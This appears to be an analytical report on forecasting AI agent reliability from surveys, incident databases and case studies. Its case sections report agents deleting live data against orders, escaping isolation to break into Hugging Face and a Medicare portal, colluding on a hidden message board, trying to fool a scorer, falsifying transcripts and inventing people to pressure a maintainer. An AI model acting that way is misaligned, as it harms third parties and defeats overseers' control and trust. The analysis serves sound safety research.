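### Why adoption can trail capability and outrun reliability

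The share of organisations with agents in production in Confluent's yearly survey rose only from 29% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, according to Help Net Security. By contrast, the time horizon of models grows about sevenfold in a year at the doubling time METR has measured since 2023. Most of the obstacles companies describe remain even when models improve. Deloitte's respondents blamed scattered data (72%), difficulty trusting and governing agents (70%) and the cost and complexity of connecting agents to other systems (67%). Only 5% said their business processes were highly prepared for agents. Companies also have to reorganise work designed for people, and News Anyway reports that 31% expected to have done so by 2028 and 74% by 2030.

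Part of the lag arises because yes-or-no surveys count a company with one agent in production the same as a company with 500. Confluent's three-point rise could therefore hide a large increase in the work agents do at companies that already had them. Usage logs would show that increase.

Companies can also deploy agents before they are reliable. Some can tolerate unreliable agents because mistakes do little harm or an employee checks the work. Others feel they cannot wait. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% said that their companies needed to authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive, and 91% of those same people said that their controls needed to work better.

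Some companies may not notice how unreliable their agents are. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of companies monitored only whether their agents were running properly, while 23% checked in real time whether the answers were right. The first kind of monitoring would miss an airline's agent quoting the wrong fare if it did so quickly and without a software error.

Companies withdraw agents that cause trouble. The communications company Sinch found that 62% of large enterprises had agents in production and 74% had rolled one back, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. If both figures cover the same companies, at least 12% have withdrawn an agent and now have none in production.

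The 74% is the share of companies that withdrew at least one agent, not the share of agents that failed. A company has a 75% chance of withdrawing at least one agent if it launches ten that each have a 13% chance of being withdrawn, or if it launches only one that has a 75% chance. To estimate how reliable the agents are, a forecaster needs to know how many agents the companies launched and how many they withdrew.

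## Interpreting counts of incident reports

The number of companies that have withdrawn an agent shows that agents fail, but not how often. Public databases of AI incidents list thousands of failures and grow every month, but their counts don't show how often agents fail either, because they also depend on how many people use AI and how many of its failures become known.

### How an incident reaches a database

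Most failures never get into an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass first. The table applies them, with invented percentages, to 1,000 tickets that an airline's AI agent wrongly cancelled.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
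| Detection | The customer notices the cancellation | 80% | 800 |
| Attribution | The customer realises that an AI agent caused it | 25% | 200 |
| Recording | Someone keeps evidence, such as a screenshot | 50% | 100 |
| Reporting | The evidence reaches a journalist or goes online | 10% | 10 |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | 40% | 4 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident | 50% | 2 |

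Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the final count. If the airline starts labelling the agent's messages as AI, and twice as many customers recognise the cause, the database will list four cases instead of two, even though the agent is no worse than before.

The filters also let some kinds of incident through more easily than others. One example is a chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking customer, especially if it spreads online and the company has to apologise. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. An agent that underpays one refund in 50 by a few dollars would be similarly hard to spot.

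### News databases and users' posts

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles, and on human editors, who decide which articles describe an incident. By mid-2026 it listed 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. Its growth therefore depends partly on how much time these people have.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles automatically and uses language models to identify incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). By mid-2026, it had listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so news of a lawsuit months after an incident can become a new entry. It also picks up articles about general trends that describe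 no particular event.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cleaned up the monitor's entries and merged them with two hand-edited databases. They counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came only from the monitor, so more than two-thirds of the merged record depends on automated news collection.

Users' posts can reveal failures that no journalist would write about. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected screenshots and shared conversations from the social network X.

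| Collection | Source | Delay | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles and other documents from volunteers | From a day to many months, depending on the subject | Dramatic cases, English-language news, contributors' interests |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by language models | Probably short for new stories | The same bias towards news, plus duplicates and general articles |
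| Users' posts on X | Screenshots and shared conversations, scored by a language model | Potentially minutes | Programmers and AI enthusiasts, fake or misread screenshots |

Reporting delays vary a lot within the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars and a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. A few very late reports can raise a mean, so comparing it with a median exaggerates the difference, but slow reporting still makes the most recent counts too low. If ten incidents happen every month and volunteers record only half of them in the same month, the latest month will show five and look like an improvement.

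Self-driving cars also allow a rare check on the database's accuracy. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly counts with these reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.123, so the database's counts accounted for about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most.

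The comparison is a little unfair. The database recorded at most four such incidents in any month, so its counts were bound to be noisy, and they seem to have included Teslas under human supervision and some cars outside California. Still, someone using only the database would have learned very little about when collisions rose or fell.

### Exposure, incidents per use and the share recorded

Three quantities determine how many incidents a database contains:

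recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × share recorded

Suppose an airline's agent handles 100,000 requests in a year and makes a serious mistake in one out of every 1,000. If 2% of those mistakes reach an incident database, the database records two. The next year the agent handles 300,000 requests and makes a serious mistake in one out of every 2,000, but journalists have become interested, so 4% of the mistakes reach the database. It now records six. The count has tripled even though the agent's rate of serious mistakes has halved.

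A forecaster who wants to know about reliability needs the number of incidents per use. If the share of incidents that gets recorded stays constant, it cancels out when the forecaster compares two periods. Dividing the growth in recorded incidents by the growth in use then gives the change in incidents per use.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with usage for advanced AI as a whole. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and illegal content. Its usage index combines numbers of users, messages and tokens with companies' spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents relative to usage fell by about 80%.

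The fall doesn't depend on any single series, since the final ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level when the researchers left out one at a time. They conclude that the systems are becoming more reliable per unit of usage. However, by the identity above, the ratio measures incidents per use multiplied by the share recorded. If the share recorded had fallen to a fifth of its old level, the ratio would have dropped just as far with no improvement in the systems. That share has probably fallen somewhat, because newspapers and volunteers can't increase their output 19-fold, and a chatbot's mistake is less newsworthy now than it was in 2023. Counts of banned accounts also reflect users' behaviour and a company's enforcement more than an agent's mistakes. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and would benefit if customers and insurers thought the risk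 was manageable, though the researchers also warn that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

### A framework that allows "we can't tell"

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, and giving no answer when the evidence is too weak. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] occur per [timeframe]? For the airline, the question could be "Among ticket changes that the agent handles without a clerk, how many end in a wrongly cancelled ticket per month?" The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as an incident and what counts as use before looking at the data.

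The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The best source is a direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. A news database usually gives only a minimum for harm. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst uses the trends in harm and exposure to assign one of four labels.

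| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Self-driving cars in the United States show why the trends need to be separated. Companies reported 537 incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same two years, the annual distance driven rose from roughly 57 million miles to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The label for this case is "mitigating", even though the total harm nearly doubled.

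The mileage figures are estimates, so the framework also gives each number an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 means the true value is probably between two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate. A computer draws many possible values for harm and exposure and calculates how often each label results. It moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. For self-driving cars, "mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

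The researchers' main example, chatbots and self-harm, is less secure. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, and "mitigating" received a weight of 59%. But the researchers calculated the number of bad conversations by applying failure rates derived from OpenAI's tests of its own models to every company's chatbots. The improvement is therefore OpenAI's claim about its own models, extended to the rest of the market, and was not observed in the incident data.

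The same example shows that the number of entries can be a poor measure of the number of cases. The researchers used a language model to search both news databases for matching entries and to estimate how many cases each entry in the AI Incident Database represented. They themselves removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD monitor's entries.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
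| Cases those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate events after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

Almost all of the 2025 cases in the AI Incident Database come from two entries. One covers an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers several platforms' chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. A forecaster could report that incidents had risen threefold, sixfold, tenfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on which row they used. The framework requires at least three matching entries in each period to infer a trend from a database, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

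The framework abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies. Recorded data breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The company-size figures are unreliable because the source didn't know the size of most companies, and nobody counts failed attacks. A forecaster should treat this abstention as a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

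None of the framework's worked examples involves agents that do office work or programming. To apply it to such agents, a forecaster would need to know how many tasks or actions they carried out in each period. Developers' usage logs contain these numbers, but companies rarely publish them.

### 698 incidents from posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an agent acts against its user's wishes, conceals something, or both. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop.

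The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in the remaining posts, including the text in screenshots, from 0 to 9. Posts that scored at least 5 qualified, unless they described an experiment. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event, such as 112 posts about the deleted emails.

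| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts with a score of at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold.

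Most of the incidents only just qualified, as the scores show.

| Score | What the scoring rubric requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with an ordinary error less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
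| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both covert and against the user's wishes | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About 74% of the incidents scored 5, and only 30 (4%) scored high enough to concern a sceptical expert under the rubric. If Claude had been slightly stricter and given some of these posts a 4, the total number of incidents would have fallen sharply. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

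The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models each scored it three times. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is a good result, but the 0.77 is a little inflated because the researchers used the same posts to choose the best of the nine models and to measure its accuracy.

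The bigger problem is that the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for. Only about one in 200 of the 183,420 posts that passed the first screen qualified. If Claude wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in 500, about 370 of the 895 cases, or 41%, would be false. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. However, such errors would mainly inflate the total. If the error rate stayed constant, false cases would have grown only as fast as the number of posts, which rose 1.7-fold, so they can't explain a 4.9-fold rise.

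Merging duplicates caused smaller errors. The study counts five posts about the software company Replit as five incidents. The researchers describe one as a later report of a database deletion, one as a follow-up about another case, and one as a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The deletion appears to be the one that made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few mistakes like these hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them. The researchers checked by hand only groups of three or more posts, so smaller groups may contain similar mistakes or combine separate events.

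Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether the rise merely reflected more talk about scheming, and found that incidents per screened post had nearly tripled. They accept that the rise could come from wider use of agents, more capable models or changes in what people report. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, came out during the study, as did several new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers say they can't measure how prone agents are to scheming without knowing how many interactions passed without trouble.

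In one of the more harmful cases, a user asked Google's programming agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The researchers say that poor understanding of instructions may explain such cases better than scheming does. This distinction matters less to someone forecasting reliability than to the researchers, because the user loses the data whatever the cause.

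The study is strong evidence that agents in ordinary use sometimes deceive users and get around restrictions, behavior that researchers had previously seen mainly in experiments. Many of the cases it found were missing from news databases, and the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction.

### Testing the 4.9-fold rise

The identity also applies to growth rates, so the growth factors for exposure, incidents per use and the share recorded must multiply to 4.9. If agent use tripled during the study (an assumption, since nobody has published a figure) and the share recorded rose 1.7-fold, these two changes alone would produce a 5.1-fold rise in reports, with no rise in incidents per use. The table shows the results of other assumptions.

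| Assumed growth in agent use | Change in incidents per use if the share recorded stayed the same | Change in incidents per use if the share recorded rose 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9-fold rise | 2.9-fold rise |
| 1.6-fold | 3.1-fold rise | 1.8-fold rise |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold rise | 4% fall |
| 5-fold | 2% fall | 42% fall |

The 1.6-fold row gives the growth expected from Trout and colleagues' usage index over the four months between the first and last periods. That index mainly reflects chatbots and general AI spending, but agent use probably grew faster after OpenClaw and the new programming models came out.

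The 1.7 figure for growth in reporting is also uncertain. It comes from the number of related posts, which would rise if more people used agents, even if each user was no more likely to post about a problem. In that case, the right-hand column counts some of the growth in use twice. But people may also have learned that a screenshot of a misbehaving agent attracts attention, so reporting of well-documented cases could have grown more than 1.7-fold. The researchers' statistical tests don't settle this. They show that the rise in recorded incidents was not chance and that it outpaced online discussion, but they don't measure how much people used agents.

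I would therefore give the rise only modest weight as evidence that agents became less reliable. Suppose a rise this large had a 60% chance of occurring if agents had become more likely to misbehave in each use, and a 40% chance if they had not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 30% estimate that agents had become more likely to misbehave to 39%. Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer could provide much better evidence by publishing the number of agent sessions for the same months.

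A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, because the collections draw on one another. The OECD monitor logged news of this study as a separate entry, so a forecaster who cites both the study and a rise in the monitor's entries is partly citing the same evidence. Abraham and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become a standard business model, and *The Guardian* reported this four days later as the finding of a study.

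### What mandatory reporting will make public

Laws that require companies to report incidents could greatly increase the share of incidents recorded, but the public may see little of the resulting data. Mengesha and colleagues describe three such laws.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | Does it require publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents", by a definition that excludes many harms | No |
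| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |

In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine them. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. In May 2026 no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents or encouraged voluntary reporting. An airline whose agent wrongly cancelled a thousand tickets would probably not have to report the error under any of the three laws.

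Officials may therefore learn about serious failures that forecasters never hear of. Forecasters will still depend on journalists, users and companies that choose to disclose incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with several involving their own agents in 2026. If no reports appear after a law takes effect, forecasters can infer almost nothing about how reliable agents are, because the public record would look the same whether the authorities had received no reports or hundreds. If an authority does start publishing reports, the count will jump because a larger share of incidents is being recorded. A forecaster should then start a new series instead of adding the reports to the old one.

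US securities law requires companies to publicly disclose risks to their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the stock-market filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democracy. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. A filing that warns of possible errors by AI agents is weak evidence that the company has had any, since lawyers recommend such warnings as a precaution.

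California's older rules for self-driving cars are much more useful to a forecaster, because they require the same companies to report both collisions and mileage. A comparable rule for airlines' AI agents would have to require airlines to report both how many tickets the agents wrongly cancelled and how many requests they handled.

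## What a single incident shows

One well-documented incident can prove to a forecaster that agents sometimes do something people had only worried about, even if the forecaster does not know how many incidents there were or how much people used the agents. It is usually weak evidence of how often agents behave that way.

A single incident can disprove the belief that agents never do something, but it may not help us estimate how often they do it. Suppose a news story reports that an airline's AI agent was refused access to a passenger's record and found a way around the block. One forecaster had estimated that agents do this once in 1,000 sessions, and another had estimated once in ten million. If agents run 100 million sessions a month, the first forecaster expected 100,000 cases a month and the second expected ten. Both were almost certain that there would be at least one, so the story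 gives neither a reason to prefer the other's estimate.

A single incident is better evidence of how often agents misbehave when the number of trials is known. In 122 test runs, at least one incident is almost certain if agents misbehave in one run in ten, but there is only an 11% chance of one if they misbehave in one run in 1,000. Observing an incident therefore favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of about 9, but only for agents working under the test conditions.

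### More capable and less reliable at once

The same incident can raise a forecaster's estimate of what agents can do and lower their estimate of how far people can trust them. Suppose the question is whether agents are ready to test companies' computer defences unattended. The agents must be able to find weaknesses and must stay within the systems they have permission to test. A forecaster gives the first condition a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of 60% if the first holds, so the probability of both is 30%.

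Agents in a laboratory test then break into another company's systems. The forecaster raises the first probability to 98% and cuts the second to 30%. The probability of both is now 29%, almost the same as before, but the main doubt is now whether agents will respect limits. Improvement there would raise the combined probability far more than improvement at finding weaknesses. A forecaster who had recorded only the combined figure would have missed this change.

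### Four grades of documentation

The weight of an incident also depends on who has seen the records.

| Grade | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified screenshot | A claim that others can look into | Someone may have edited or cropped it, or the agent's own account may be false |
| User's account with logs | The order of instructions and actions | The user can't see the developer's settings or the model's private reasoning |
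| Company's disclosure | An account by people who hold the full records | The company chooses what to publish |
| Outside investigation with access to records | A check by people who did not cause the incident | The company may limit the scope or remove details |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains why public reports rarely establish causes. An agent may fail because of its training, its task and tools, or a misunderstanding. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Incident databases usually lack the most sensitive of these records, such as the model's written reasoning. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards running. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation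 to take weeks or months.

Each claim about an incident gets its own grade, because people often document what happened much better than why it happened.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a software-business community, was trying out Replit's programming agent when it deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives despite his order to freeze all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. According to SFist (2025), he posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

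The screenshots alone would have received the lowest grade. But two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database. He had good reason to deny this if it was false, so the deletion is well established.

The agent's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it acted. A model that writes "I panicked" is producing a plausible sentence about itself, and this agent's other statements were unreliable. It wrote to Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then did. Masad promised a postmortem to determine what had happened, according to NDTV.

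The Replit case is the most relevant in this section to ordinary deployments, because it involved a customer using a commercial product. The agent had permission to change live data while it was still developing the program, and the only safeguard was a written instruction not to. Replit later began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The case shows that an instruction is a poor substitute for removing the permission, but it is weak evidence about how often newer agents ignore instructions.

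### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

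Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The victim and the developer therefore both had records of the intrusion. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and METR released its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

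| | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI, with outside security advisers | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
| Period | May to July, including OpenAI's response | Mainly July 7–13 |
| Why agents attacked | They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material or solutions for their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
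| Earlier warnings and planned repairs | Described | Mostly outside the agreed scope |

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

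The disagreement over the agents' motive affects where a forecaster should expect similar behavior. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. On that account, the danger is greatest where agents can get access to the answers. On METR's account, it could arise wherever an agent cannot do a task honestly and expects someone to check the result.

METR's investigation had limits too. OpenAI set its scope and could remove any information that was not already public, though METR says it noted every important removal. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents were often unreliable. The investigators say that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outsiders influenced how they drafted the report, but they stand by its conclusions. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts,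 so even a user with complete logs has reason to check whether the agent could have altered them.

OpenAI's own report is the better source on what the company missed. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. These admissions are credible because they embarrass OpenAI. Axios made them the headline of its article, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

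About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000, that is no more than 3.5%. But the agents recruited one another, and there might have been no attack at all if the first message board had failed. An estimate of how often agents fail this way should therefore treat the 700 as closer to one event than to 700 separate failures.

Several conditions of the incident differ from ordinary use. Customers could not buy the research model, the usual safeguards were off, and thousands of agents shared a service that let them communicate. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour, but METR did not set out to check this. Agents in ordinary use do also face impossible tasks, such as when airline customers ask for changes that the fare rules forbid.

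### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in late July. It had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, but some acted against real people and organisations instead. AISI's *Incident Report* is unusually useful because it gives the number of runs. The ranges below are Wilson intervals calculated from its figures.

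| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes independent runs and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI also counted 19 actions, most of which were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the volunteer in charge to accept the code. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

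AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs where the prompt worked, so the faulty prompt can't explain every case.

AISI's account is slightly better documentation than a company's disclosure because AISI did not build the models and has less reason to excuse them. But AISI designed the test and has an interest in how people judge that design. It plans an outside review by METR.

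Experts drew different lessons in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of agents "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who equipped them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes despite their developers' strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the 8% to office work, but Hobbhahn's point and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for exceeding its authorised tasks, are reasons to expect a rate above zero there. A case in which nobody had asked the agent to hack would help to settle the disagreement.

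### The Medicare portal and the delay in disclosure

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental agent a research question about government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent could not get the figures normally, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The public did not learn of the incident until later. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor, since the portal held aggregate statistics and not patients' records.

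The task was ordinary office research, so the case weakens the argument that agents break in only when told to hack. It doesn't show how often commercial products would do this, because the agent lacked public models' usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November, reports that OpenAI found the case by reviewing "billions" of training and test runs. A handful of cases in billions of runs could mean that such behaviour is very rare, or that the review missed most of it.

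The documents also allow an exact timeline, in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 19 | Prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime minister tells the public | 97 |

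More than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. Another 29 days passed before it notified the agency by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

The first accounts also understated the incident. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but later said the agent had accessed credentials, among other things, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The deputy prime minister had said that agents' visits to three other government sites seemed entirely normal. OpenAI then disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to reach a Victorian health system. A forecaster should therefore treat an early account as provisional and check for updates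 after a month or two.

The Hugging Face attack became public within five days because the victim noticed it, and AISI's incident became public within ten because a security team noticed unusual traffic. Incidents that nobody notices at the time take much longer to become public, if they ever do. The cases available in the first few weeks therefore over-represent attacks that someone noticed at the time.

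### Runs of disclosures and quiet periods

Companies and testers disclosed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. On August 4 alone, two testing organisations reported new cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These disclosures do not by themselves show that agents had suddenly become more dangerous.

Part of the run of incident reports came from closer searching. The Hugging Face attack prompted a review that produced several disclosures, including the Medicare case, which OpenAI found. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI later added another Australian case, involving a wildfire database. A chart by publication date would place the Medicare break-in in September, three months after it happened. Forecasters should date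 incidents by when they happened, and count those that came from the same review separately from those that someone noticed at the time.

New behaviour probably also contributed. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and describes what it saw in July as new. But its monitoring was not designed to watch agents during a test, so AISI might have missed earlier cases. It is now auditing its past evaluations. If it finds many similar cases among older models, scrutiny explains more of the run, but if a thorough search finds none, the behaviour is more likely to be new.

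Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in Scientific American against lumping the cases together. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI granted access on purpose. Better isolation would have prevented some incidents but not others. He sees the common factor as the fact that nobody was monitoring the agents.

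The delays also make a lack of reports weak evidence of safety. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that developers have fixed the problem, and three months pass without a report. If they have not fixed it, three incidents would have occurred, each with a 10% chance of becoming public within the three months. The chance of no reports would then be 0.9³, or 73%, so the forecaster's estimate would rise only to 37%. If each incident had a 60% chance of becoming public in time, the chance of no reports would be about 6%, and the estimate would rise to 87%.

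A lack of public incident reports can be misleading. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for weeks, had reached the internet without permission and had broken into the Medicare portal, but the public had not heard about any of it.

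## Combining the evidence in one forecast

A forecaster may have a benchmark score, some customer announcements, a survey and an incident report that all bear on one question and point in different directions. Bayes' rule can combine them into a single probability, but most of the work comes before and after the multiplication. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write a question that a named source will answer by a stated date.
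2. Set a prior from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before.
3. List the evidence, including anything that should have appeared by now but hasn't.
4. Give each item a likelihood ratio.
5. Remove double counting.
6. Change the doubtful numbers one at a time and see whether the answer changes.
7. Record the forecast, and score it when the answer arrives.

Intelligence analysts have a similar method that needs no arithmetic, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Heuer (1999) lists its steps in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book published by the Central Intelligence Agency. Analysts draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They delete any evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and they try to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them. Then they ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical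 pieces of evidence were wrong.

The example below is a forecast of whether companies will let agents work for longer between checks. The survey figures are real, but all the probabilities are invented.

### A question with a definite answer

A good forecasting question is whether most deployed agents in a late-2027 repeat of the Berkeley survey will run more than ten steps before a person intervenes. In 2025, only 32% did. A forecast that "agents will become more autonomous" would be too vague to score.

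Even this question needs its terms defined. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles "can execute autonomously until user input is required". The answer options were four or fewer, ten or fewer, tens, hundreds, and so on up to no limit. The forecaster should count "tens" and above as more than ten. The paper describes the 68% at ten or fewer as running "at most 10 steps" in one place and "fewer than 10" in another, so it is safer to quote the answer options.

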